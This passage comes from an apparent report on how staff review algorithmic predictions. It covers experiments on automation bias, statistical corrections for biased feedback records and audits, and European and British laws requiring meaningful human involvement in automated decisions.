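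The AI was always wrong in this block, so the physicians' 58% accuracy means they rejected its answer more than half the time. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly. As in Allegheny County, reviewers may correct individual cases while the fault persists, so an agency needs another way to detect it.

Making people think harder also takes time. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk, 2026) compared AI recommendations with "hypothesis-driven" support, which leaves people to do more of the weighing of possible answers themselves. Participants took 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with recommendations, a difference of more than five hours over 1,000 decisions. Accuracy did not differ significantly. Recommendations made participants more inclined than the control group to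 give a positive answer, while hypothesis-driven support did not. The extra time may therefore have preserved people's own standard for saying yes, but it did not help them tell true cases from false ones.

### Letting people change the prediction

Letting reviewers change a prediction allows them to correct it, but it can also do harm. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 short profiles with facts such as family background, favourite subject and career plans. For each profile, they received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers chose estimates from the two sources that were almost identical. They randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged and let the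 other 184 adjust it as much as they liked.

The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants changed 63% of the estimates, even though the form had already filled them in, so they were not just approving whatever they were shown. But they adjusted the least accurate quarter of estimates, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, less often than the rest (60% versus 64%) and by smaller amounts (an average of 9.6 percentiles versus 11.3).

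This is probably because participants had only the same nine facts as the model. A large error usually means that a pupil did unusually well or badly for someone with that profile, and nothing in the profile indicates this. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff could open the family's records and knew what the caller had said. An agency deciding whether to let staff override a tool should therefore ask what information they have that the tool lacks, since even a careful reviewer can't spot an error without evidence of it.

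Sele and Chugunova also did not show participants the true results during the task, because staff in many jobs do not find out quickly whether a prediction was right. If participants had seen each pupil's actual rank, they might have learned to adjust less, or to adjust different profiles.

Letting staff adjust an accurate tool's predictions may be worth a small loss in accuracy if they would otherwise ignore the tool. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2018 that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. Sele and Chugunova took the task for their Swiss experiment from that study. Their participants chose the model over another person's estimates 66% of the time when they had to accept the result, and about 73% when they could adjust it.

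An agency could try to limit the loss of accuracy by capping how far staff may adjust a prediction. But a cap would also block the large corrections that matter most when a tool malfunctions, so staff would need a separate way to report a score that seems badly wrong. The agency should not use staff confidence to judge whether the arrangement works. Participants who could make adjustments were less accurate than those who could not, yet they rated their confidence in their predictions higher, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

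### Giving reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

On the forms used in Riyadh's hospitals and by the Home Office, staff are asked for a reason only when they reject the computer's advice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested requiring a reason for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. University students in a data science course each wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data. An AI then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, four sound and four flawed, as the researchers had instructed. The flawed ones cited an invented or misapplied theory, proposed an irrelevant source of data, drew an illogical conclusion or recommended the wrong structure.

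The main comparison covered 129 students. About half accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the rest also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

| | Accept or reject only | Accept or reject, with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

The requirement led students to reject many more of the flawed suggestions without making them suspicious of suggestions in general. Their acceptance of sound suggestions rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

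Yet many of the reasons were poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding" and "extra evidence always nice", and some pasted the same phrase into several boxes. The requirement evidently had some effect before anyone read the answers, perhaps because having to write about a suggestion made students look at it again. A supervisor who sees a weak reason therefore cannot conclude that the requirement achieved nothing. But the requirement did not give students knowledge they lacked. Those who rejected the illogical conclusion usually identified what was wrong with it, but those who rejected the irrelevant data or the wrong structure often said only that the change was unnecessary.

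Among students who did not accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from about two minutes to about five, or roughly 22 seconds more per suggestion. The benefit of that time depends heavily on how often the tool errs:

extra time per flawed suggestion avoided = 22 seconds ÷ (share flawed × 0.24)

In the experiment, where half the suggestions were flawed, students spent about three extra minutes for each flawed suggestion they no longer accepted. If only 5% were flawed, the figure would be about half an hour. That might be worthwhile in a child protection office but not for correcting prose.

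The experiment supports asking for reasons. But because it had no group that gave reasons only for rejections, as agencies' rules require, it cannot show that asking for reasons for both acceptances and rejections works better.

### How correcting errors affects trust

Staff who report a tool's mistakes may come to think worse of it. Honeycutt and colleagues (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, gave 153 people the output of a simulated system that found human faces in photographs. One group marked each result right or wrong. The other also corrected the errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces. The group that made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not it improved. Both groups gave feedback, so the experiment compared more demanding feedback with less demanding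 feedback.

A later study by the same team, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), found weaker effects. Its first experiment combined some of the original data with new groups, for a total of 107 participants. Everyone reviewed 90 photographs in three rounds, and the system was right 80% of the time in each round. People who corrected the boxes did not report significantly lower trust, and the difference in their estimates of accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance, although according to the abstract, feedback lowered both. They did rate the system's change over time more negatively than people who only marked results right or wrong. Because the study reused earlier data, it is not an independent replication.

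Honeycutt and colleagues think that people remember errors better when they have to spend time fixing them. Suppose a person looks at ten results for five seconds each, and two are wrong. If they only mark the errors, they spend a fifth of their time on them. If they also have to redraw the boxes, which adds 20 seconds per error, they spend more than half their time on errors, even though the system is just as accurate.

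Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference in this experiment. In two further experiments, participants reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science, and some of them edited the list of words it treated as most important. Feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and participants thought the system improved over time when it did not. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that choosing important words feels like teaching the system a preference, while redrawing a box feels like correcting its mistake. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

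Lower trust would help staff who accept predictions too readily but harm those who already dismiss good ones. The photograph experiment measured people's opinions of the system, not whether they later relied on it too much or too little. An agency that collects corrections could reduce the risk by regularly telling staff how often the tool is right, so they do not have to judge it by the errors they remember fixing.

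### When errors become rare

An accurate tool leaves reviewers few errors to find, and those errors may be the hardest to spot. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) studied this with four commercial face recognition algorithms. These algorithms score how similar two photographs are and declare a match if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the people who are wrongly matched look more alike.

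In one experiment, 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs of photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom an algorithm would have wrongly matched at one of three security levels, and three showed the same person. Volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches at the lowest level and 21% at the highest. The share they missed at the highest level also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy, so an agency should test a tool with its own reviewers before buying it.

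A stricter threshold can still leave far fewer errors in total, even if reviewers miss a larger share of the false matches. In a million comparisons between different people, a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000 produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers who miss about 9% of them leave roughly 90. A threshold that lets through one in 100,000 produces ten, and reviewers who miss 21% of those leave about two.

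The review itself becomes harder to justify, however. Suppose a reviewer spends one minute on each match:

review time per error caught = 1 minute ÷ (share of matches that are false × share of those caught)

If one match in 100 is false and the reviewer catches 91.5% of false matches, each error caught takes about 1.8 hours of reviewing. If one in 10,000 is false and the reviewer catches 79%, each takes about 211 hours, or more than five weeks of work. A supervisor would find it difficult to keep anyone attentive for that long when errors are so rare.

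The same reviewer would also question many correct matches. Volunteers recognised only 67% of the same-person pairs and answered "different" or "not sure" for the rest. At that rate, someone reviewing 10,000 matches with one false match among them would probably catch it but would also question about 3,300 correct ones. This overstates the problem for most real systems, because the researchers chose the hardest same-person pairs, and volunteers who saw mostly pairs of different people may have learned to expect different people. But a trained examiner who questioned only 1% of correct matches would still raise about 100 needless queries.

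A supervisor could plant errors so that reviewers see them more often. If a reviewer checks 50 predictions a day and the tool is wrong 1% of the time, a real error appears about every two days. Planting one error a day would triple the number the reviewer sees and add only 2% to the caseload. Planted errors also help train reviewers, because the supervisor knows the answer and can immediately tell them what they missed. A child protection worker might otherwise wait two years to learn whether a prediction came true.

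Tao and colleagues used their flawed suggestions partly in this way, as material for a class discussion in which students compared their decisions. They did not test whether students caught more errors afterwards. Neely also recommends planting errors, but mainly to measure how many of them reviewers catch. A training programme would need realistic errors, since practice on obvious mistakes may not help with the lookalikes that remain at a strict setting. Past errors would be a good source. The agency would also have to remove each planted case before anyone acted on it.

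### From short tasks to daily work

Participants in most of these experiments met far more errors than staff would with a good tool, and met them over a few minutes.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of predictions that were wrong | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Online participants | 25% | 15 minutes |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, photographs | Online participants | 20% | 11 minutes |
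| Tao and colleagues | Students | 50% | A few minutes for the decisions |
| Edakoth and colleagues | Untrained volunteers | 75% | Up to 10 minutes |

Reviewers who often see mistakes have good reason to keep looking for them. These participants also had no backlog, and their answers created no further work, whereas confirming a sepsis alert does. People would therefore probably catch a smaller share of errors in daily work. Neely similarly doubts that a credit officer who approves an AI's output fifty times a day would do better than the physicians in the heart sound study, who knew they were in an experiment.

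Child protection staff and radiologists know their work far better than online participants know the carbohydrate content of a meal, so the experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Even the direction is uncertain for blind review, which seemed to help when people judged meals but not when physicians judged heart sounds.

The experiments also provide little evidence about boredom. Faas and colleagues point out that people who oversee an AI for long periods may find the work monotonous and remote from the expertise they trained for. Participants in their workshops preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI was likely to make, or to focus on borderline marks, instead of checking everything. They also wanted to discuss cases with other reviewers. Testing whether these changes improve accuracy over months would require a longer trial.

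*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment in a working admissions office, covering 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. Two models of similar accuracy scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. Their scores differed for 73% of applicants, usually because the models were trained on different years of past decisions. The researchers showed admissions officers one of the two scores, chosen at random. The officers could not see whether the other score differed, so the experiment tested the effect of an uncertain score, not the effect of telling officers about the uncertainty.

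Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by a statistically insignificant 0.42 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that decisions barely depended on which score officers saw. The data rule out an increase of more than about one percentage point. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted, so a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

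When the models disagreed, their scores also differed by only about two points on average. Officers may have ignored the scores, or used them but reasonably treated a 6 and an 8 as similar. The university offered the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and officers also read essays and recommendation letters that could outweigh it. The effect might be larger in an office that presented the score as a recommendation or required staff to explain why they departed from it.

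## What feedback records can show about accuracy

The share of a tool's flags that staff agree with may be far from the share that are correct, so it can be a misleading measure of accuracy. In an invented example, a tool flags 1,000 cases, and 300 of the flags are correct. Reviewers agree with 80% of the correct flags and 40% of the incorrect ones. They therefore agree with 52% of all flags, although only 30% are correct.

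| | True cases | Not true cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reviewer agrees | 240 | 280 | 520 |
| Flagged, reviewer disagrees | 60 | 420 | 480 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tool's precision is 30%, its sensitivity is 60% (300 of 500) and its specificity is about 93% (8,800 of 9,500). The agency cannot calculate these figures from its feedback records, which contain only the totals in the last column. In those records, reviewers agreed with 52% of flags, so anyone who mistook agreement for accuracy would think the tool is much better than it is.

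### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Applied to the flags, it is:

precision = (agreement rate − false agreement rate) ÷ (reviewers' sensitivity + reviewers' specificity − 1)

precision = (0.52 − 0.40) ÷ (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30%

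Reviewers' agreement rate is the share of all flags they agree with. Their sensitivity is the share of true flags they agree with. Their false agreement rate is the share of false flags they agree with, and their specificity is the share of false flags they reject. These reviewers agree with 80% of true flags and 40% of false flags, so their agreement rate would be 80% if every flag were true and 40% if every flag were false. Their actual rate of 52% is three tenths of the way from 40% to 80%, so 30% of the flags are true.

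The agency cannot calculate the reviewers' error rates from the feedback alone. It has to check independently whether some of the flags were true, then compare the results with the reviewers' answers. Small mistakes in estimating these rates can greatly change the calculated precision. If the agency assumed that reviewers agreed with 35% of false flags instead of 40%, the formula would give a precision of 38%. Assuming 50% would give 7%, and assuming 55% would give a negative number.

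Correction also produces impossible rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used an AI system to check whether recommended products existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, it estimated the checker's specificity from three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated checker flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction could recover them.

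Reviewers' error rates also depend on who they are and what the form asks of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they reported, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. An agency that measures error rates using keen volunteers and a short form may therefore misjudge the rates of its ordinary staff.

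Suppose the agency independently checks 100 random flags, finds that 30 are true, and estimates the reviewers' error rates exactly right. Using the variance formula that Edwards and colleagues give, the 95% interval for the corrected precision runs from about 6% to 54%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that this type of interval performs poorly, so the range is only a guide. If the agency instead ignores the feedback and uses only the 30 true flags out of 100, the interval is about 21% to 39%. The correction does worse because it uses the checked flags only to estimate the reviewers' error rates, and small errors in those rates greatly change the corrected precision.

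A newer method combines both kinds of data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with PPI++, which starts from the checked cases and adjusts the result according to how the feedback on them differs from the feedback on the rest:

estimate = share true in checked flags + λ × (agreement on other flags − agreement on checked flags)

The weight λ is larger when feedback matches the truth more closely. In the example, λ would be about 0.3, and adding feedback on the other 900 flags would shrink the interval only slightly, to about 22–38%, because the reviewers are not very accurate.

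The Rogan-Gladen correction is more useful when an agency already has good error rates and wants to apply them to a new batch of flags or a new tool. It works only if reviewers make mistakes at the same rates as before. Those rates may change, since volunteers in the face recognition experiment missed more false matches when the algorithm was stricter. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests measuring the rates with less work by checking a small first sample, then checking more of whichever kind of case contributes most to the uncertainty. In the example, those are the false flags.

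### Auditing the cases the tool left alone

Neither correction provides any information about the 200 true cases that the tool missed. If the tool had missed 2,000, its sensitivity would have been 13% rather than 60%, but the feedback on the 1,000 flags could have been the same.

To estimate the number missed, the agency could audit 500 of the 9,000 unflagged cases at random. It should expect to find about 11 true ones (500 × 200 ÷ 9,000). If it finds exactly 11:

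missed cases = 9,000 × 11 ÷ 500 = 198

sensitivity = 300 ÷ (300 + 198) ≈ 60%

specificity = 8,802 ÷ (8,802 + 700) ≈ 93%

The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 11 cases. The 95% interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 100 to 350, so sensitivity could be between 46% and 75%, even if the agency knew for certain that 300 flags were true. Specificity barely changes across that range, because a hundred cases more or less make little difference among 9,500.

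Auditors need to be far more accurate than the reviewers in the example. Staff who wrongly say "true" in 40% of false cases would report about 200 true cases among the 500, nearly all of them mistakes. Even auditors who were wrong about 1% of the false cases would add about five false cases to the 11 true ones, which would lower the estimated sensitivity to 51%. The agency may therefore need a medical test, a later outcome or a panel of experts to establish which cases are true.

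At 20 minutes per case, the audit takes 167 hours, or about 15 hours for each missed case it finds. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many cases. The agency can save some of this time by sampling more heavily where missed cases are more likely. Suppose 120 of the 200 missed cases are among the 1,000 with scores just below the threshold. Auditing about 145 of those and 355 of the other 8,000, then weighting the results accordingly, would be as precise as auditing about 700 at random. Auditing only the cases just below the threshold would overlook the other 80 missed cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) develops a similar approach for estimating the risk of extreme losses, first collecting the outcomes that remove the most uncertainty for the effort required.

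### When flagged cases get more checks

An agency may already know the truth about some unflagged cases, but it usually checks flagged ones more often. This causes verification bias, in which the tool's measured accuracy is wrong because the cases that someone checked are not typical of all cases. Suppose the agency learns the truth about 90% of flagged cases and 5% of unflagged ones:

| | True cases found | Not true cases found | Checked | All cases |
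|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 630 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 440 | 450 | 9,000 |

The tool's real sensitivity is 60% and its real specificity is 93%. Using only the checked cases, the agency would calculate a sensitivity of 96% (270 of 280) and a specificity of 41% (440 of 1,070), so the tool would seem to miss almost nothing and to raise far too many false flags.

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales the results from the checked cases in each row up to the whole row. Here, 30% of the checked flags are true, which implies 300 true cases among all 1,000 flags. The share among checked unflagged cases is 2.2%, which implies 200 true cases among all 9,000. The corrected sensitivity is 300 ÷ 500, or 60%.

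The correction works only if the checked cases in each row are typical of that row. If staff checked 450 unflagged cases because something worried them and found 50 true cases, the correction would imply 1,000 missed cases and a sensitivity of 23%.

The corrected result also depends heavily on a few cases. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which doctors took biopsies from 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. If two of the 40 had cancer, the corrected sensitivity was 77%, but if only one did, it was 87%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which doctors checked 10%. The corrected result was about as precise as one from 100 people who had all been checked.

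Newer methods have not removed this limitation. In *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) tested a method that rebuilds the full set of cases by repeatedly sampling the checked ones, giving more weight to types of case that staff rarely checked. They applied it to an old breast cancer test for which only 88 of 900 patients had a biopsy. The uncorrected sensitivity was 79%. The new method gave 29% (interval roughly 18% to 55%), and the Begg-Greenes correction also gave 29% (roughly 13% to 45%).

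### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Verification bias is easier to correct when the agency can go back and check more cases. Further checking is impossible with selective labels, since nobody can find out whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released.

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 defendants as likely to miss court. Judges jail 400 and release 600, of whom 120 miss court. If the jailed defendants would have behaved like the released ones, as the Begg-Greenes approach assumes, precision is 20%. But judges may have jailed the riskier people for reasons that are not in the data. Without the Begg-Greenes assumption, the agency can say only that precision is between 12%, if none of the 400 would have missed court, and 52%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives ranges when decision-makers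 may have used information missing from the records.

Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), proposed a method called contraction, which uses differences in judges' leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter judge, with a similar mix of cases, releases 70 of 100. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the 20 with the highest risk scores. The remaining 70 were all released, so researchers know how many committed misconduct and can compare that number with the number among the stricter judge's 70. Unlike the method that Angelova and colleagues used, contraction does not require researchers to extend a trend beyond the most lenient judge, but it cannot test release rates higher than that judge's.

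Selective labels can even reverse a prediction. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from a heart tracing which patients would need a procedure to open or bypass a blocked artery. Among patients whose arteries doctors had examined with a catheter, the models scored a randomly chosen patient who needed the procedure above a randomly chosen patient who did not 74% to 77% of the time. Among patients who had not had this examination, the equivalent figure for predicting serious heart problems within 30 days was 38% to 48%, below the 50% expected by chance.

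Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal tracing usually gets the invasive test only if something else looks wrong, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal tracing may therefore appear to indicate danger, and the model wrongly applies this pattern to untested patients. Outcomes were also measured differently in the two groups, which could explain some of the gap. But models trained only on types of heart attack that show up clearly on a tracing still ranked untested patients fairly well (68% to 71%), which supports Schubert and colleagues' explanation.

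### Reviewers who have already seen the score

Reviewers who see a score before judging a case may move towards it, which makes their feedback look like independent support for the tool. In the example, suppose that seeing the score raises reviewers' agreement to 90% for true flags and 60% for false ones. They now agree with 69% of flags. If the agency applies the error rates it measured when reviewers could not see the score, the correction gives:

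precision = (0.69 − 0.40) ÷ (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ≈ 73%

The true figure is still 30%. The agency needs to measure error rates under the same conditions as the feedback.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, found this kind of inflation in an experiment with 410 people who labelled the themes of quotes from community conversations. People who saw an AI's suggested labels often adopted them. When the researchers used those people's labels to mark the AI's work, its measured performance rose significantly. People also took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 91 seconds on the main set of quotes compared with 54 seconds without them, although those with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were.

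### Predictions that staff prevent from coming true

When staff act on a correct prediction, they may prevent the event, and the flag will then appear false in the records. Suppose reviewers in the example arrange help for the 240 people whose true flags they agreed with, and this prevents the event for half of them. Only 180 of the 1,000 flagged people then have the event. The tool's recorded precision falls from 30% to 18%, and its recorded sensitivity falls from 60% to 47% (180 of 380), although its predictions are no worse.

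Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found a large effect of this kind in simulations. When a tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, its recorded sensitivity was about 40% below the true value and its precision about 65% below. They propose adding back the events that staff prevented:

corrected precision = recorded precision + (events prevented ÷ flags) = 18% + (120 ÷ 1,000) = 30%

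The agency cannot easily tell whether staff prevented 120 events. It needs a good estimate of how well the help works for the people who receive it, which is hard to obtain because sicker or riskier people may be more likely to get help.

Leaving out everyone who received help would not solve the problem, because the people who remain may be unusual. Withholding the help or the score from a random group would give an unbiased answer, but Ansari and colleagues point out that this is hard to justify once the tool is part of normal care. In a randomised trial, the standard approach is to measure the tool's accuracy only in the group without the intervention. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, developed a way to reweight the other group's data so that it can be used too. In their tests, this method was more reliable for choosing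 the better of two models.

Falling accuracy can therefore be a good sign. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can also make patients worse off and still predict well after its introduction. If doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts that a patient will do badly, the patient may do badly for lack of treatment, and the prediction will seem correct. In the West Midlands, few officers used the dashboard, so prevention probably doesn't explain the fall in the model's precision from 96% to 38%.

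### When only critics respond

If feedback is optional, reviewers who disagree with a flag may be more likely to leave it. Suppose reviewers leave feedback on 10% of the flags they agree with and 60% of the flags they disagree with. The agency receives 52 responses that agree and 288 that disagree, an agreement rate of 15% instead of the true 52%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would give a negative precision, so the agency would at least know there was a problem.

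A milder imbalance is harder to notice. If 15% of disagreements lead to feedback, the agency receives 52 responses that agree and 72 that disagree. The agreement rate is 42%, and the corrected precision is about 5%, which is a possible value but a sixth of the true one.

More optional feedback would not correct the imbalance. The agency could instead pick 100 flags at random and make sure it gets an answer for each. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians evaluated 89% of the sepsis alerts, so missing answers could distort the results much less. Optional comments are still useful for finding faults, as the angry comments in Boston showed, but an agency should not use them to calculate an accuracy rate.

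### Retraining a tool on its own results

Developers may want to use feedback to train the next version of a tool. In the example, they might label the 520 cases where reviewers agreed with the flag as true and all other cases as false. More than half of those "true" labels would be wrong. The new version would also be trained on 260 true cases labelled false: the 60 that reviewers dismissed and the 200 that the tool never flagged. The old tool would have a sensitivity of 100% when measured against these labels, because it had flagged every case labelled true.

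The errors can grow with each round of retraining. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) repeatedly trained an image classifier on a mix of human labels and the classifier's own labels. The classifier labeled too many pictures as dogs, and this bias grew over the rounds, faster when more of the labels were its own. Overall accuracy still rose by about two percentage points over 90 rounds because the classifier had more data, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the growing bias.

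Correctly recorded outcomes can also distort a tool's predictions if they come only from people it selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for people the model accepts, and all of them turn out well. Retraining makes the model as confident as its settings allow, because no outcome in its training data contradicts its predictions. Similarly, a lender that never lends to people with low scores would not discover that many of them would repay.

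One remedy is to keep a random group whose treatment does not depend on the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how developers can retrain on such a group's outcomes, though it notes that this is difficult in some medical settings. If an agency cannot keep such a group, it can at least train on audited cases, including unflagged ones, and test each new version on cases that neither the old version nor its reviewers selected.

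### What the records are good for

Ordinary records can still reveal many problems, often more cheaply than an audit. The clearest of these are faults in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues traced the false zeros in Allegheny County by comparing the inputs the tool had used at the time with the same inputs recalculated later. Some differences were not errors. For example, investigators sometimes later identified a different person as the suspected abuser. Any agency that stores the inputs behind each score can run the same comparison.

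Records can also reveal missing or outdated data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes MedLog, a system that records how hospitals use AI tools. In the logs, one model's risk scores fell when patients' laboratory results became outdated. A doctor might take this drop as a sign of recovery. When the researchers matched the predictions with outcomes, they also found that the model predicted respiratory failure better in patients under 50 than in those 65 or over.

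A change in the agreement rate can be an early sign of drift, a change in a tool's performance as people, practices or data change. With 1,000 flags a month and a usual agreement rate of 52%, chance alone would rarely move the rate by more than three percentage points. A fall to 45% therefore deserves attention, although the cause could be the tool, new reviewers or a different mix of cases. Outcomes would be better evidence, but they may take years to observe. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome in the meantime, such as five-day survival for a tool that predicts 30-day survival.

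Differences between offices or groups are useful in the same way. If one office agrees with 52% of flags and another with 25%, a manager could have each office review 50 of the other's flags. If each office's agreement rate stays about the same, the offices have different standards. If the two rates switch, the tool may work less well in one area. Staff may also disagree with the tool because their aims differ from those it was designed for, as Cheng and colleagues found. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a system that groups similar written comments from clinicians to identify types of error that could affect patients.

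Time stamps can show that a reviewer did not have time to read a file. A 1,500-word record takes about six minutes to read, so a reviewer who opens and closes hundreds of them in ten seconds each is almost certainly giving feedback without reading them, unless they have read them elsewhere. A long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file, because they may have left it open while doing something else.

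### Choosing a check

An agency can learn more than these records show by having staff assess a sample of cases without seeing the predictions, using second reviewers or planting cases with known answers. The times below assume 20 minutes for a full independent check, six for an ordinary review and 30 to prepare a realistic planted case.

| Check | Staff time | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
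| Blind sample of 100 flagged and 500 unflagged cases | 200 hours | The tool's precision, sensitivity and specificity | Rare kinds of error |
| Second reviewer for 100 flags | 10 hours | How consistently staff judge the same flag | Errors both reviewers make, and all unflagged cases |
| 100 planted flags | 60 hours | How often reviewers accept true and false flags | The tool's own accuracy |

Having a second person review the same flags is inexpensive, but the results can be hard to interpret. Two people with the error rates in the example, judging independently, would give the same answer for 57% of flags, compared with 50% if each agreed with a random 52% of flags. A result that low would show that the feedback is unreliable. A high figure would not establish that the feedback is right, however. Beck and colleagues note that reviewers who have seen the same AI suggestion may agree because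 it influenced them both.

Planted cases provide the error rates for the Rogan-Gladen correction. The agency can reuse them with other reviewers, which cuts the time for the next 100 reviews to ten hours. The planted cases need to be as difficult as real ones. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people failed about 12% of simple check questions, with no significant difference between those who saw AI suggestions and those who did not, even though the suggestions strongly influenced answers to the other questions. Easy planted cases can therefore catch reviewers who are not reading but miss those influenced by the score.

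Blind samples take the most time, mainly because of the unflagged cases. An agency that can spare only 33 hours could check 100 random flags and get a usable estimate of precision, but it would not know how many true cases the tool misses.

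## Laws that require human review

Few laws require an agency to run checks like these. Most instead require someone with authority to take a real part in the decision. Courts and regulators then have to judge, usually from documents, whether that person did.

### European and British rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 restrict solely automated decisions in this way. He ranks this approach as the least stringent of three. An organisation can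 avoid the restriction by adding a human reviewer, so it has a reason to exaggerate what the reviewer does.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way to avoid the rules on automated decisions. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

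The judgment did not set a percentage for when a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A high rate of agreement between the lender's decisions and the scores would not be enough to prove it, because the lender might usually reach the same conclusion without the score.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for human oversight between the developer and the organisation using the tool. Under Article 14, developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must design them so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start on 2 August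 2026 for uses such as hiring. In May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

When a system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. In the face recognition experiment, volunteers missed 21% of false matches at the strictest setting. If two reviewers made mistakes independently, both would miss about 4% (0.21 × 0.21). The real figure would probably be higher, because a close lookalike is likely to fool both.

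The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act permits more automated decisions than before and mainly restricts those that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other solely automated decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. This gives organisations less reason to add a token review to every case, but a person may then look only at the cases someone complains about.

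### What the Dutch regulator counts as real intervention

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation paper *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives practical detail on the European test. It quotes EU regulators' guidance that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than "a token gesture".

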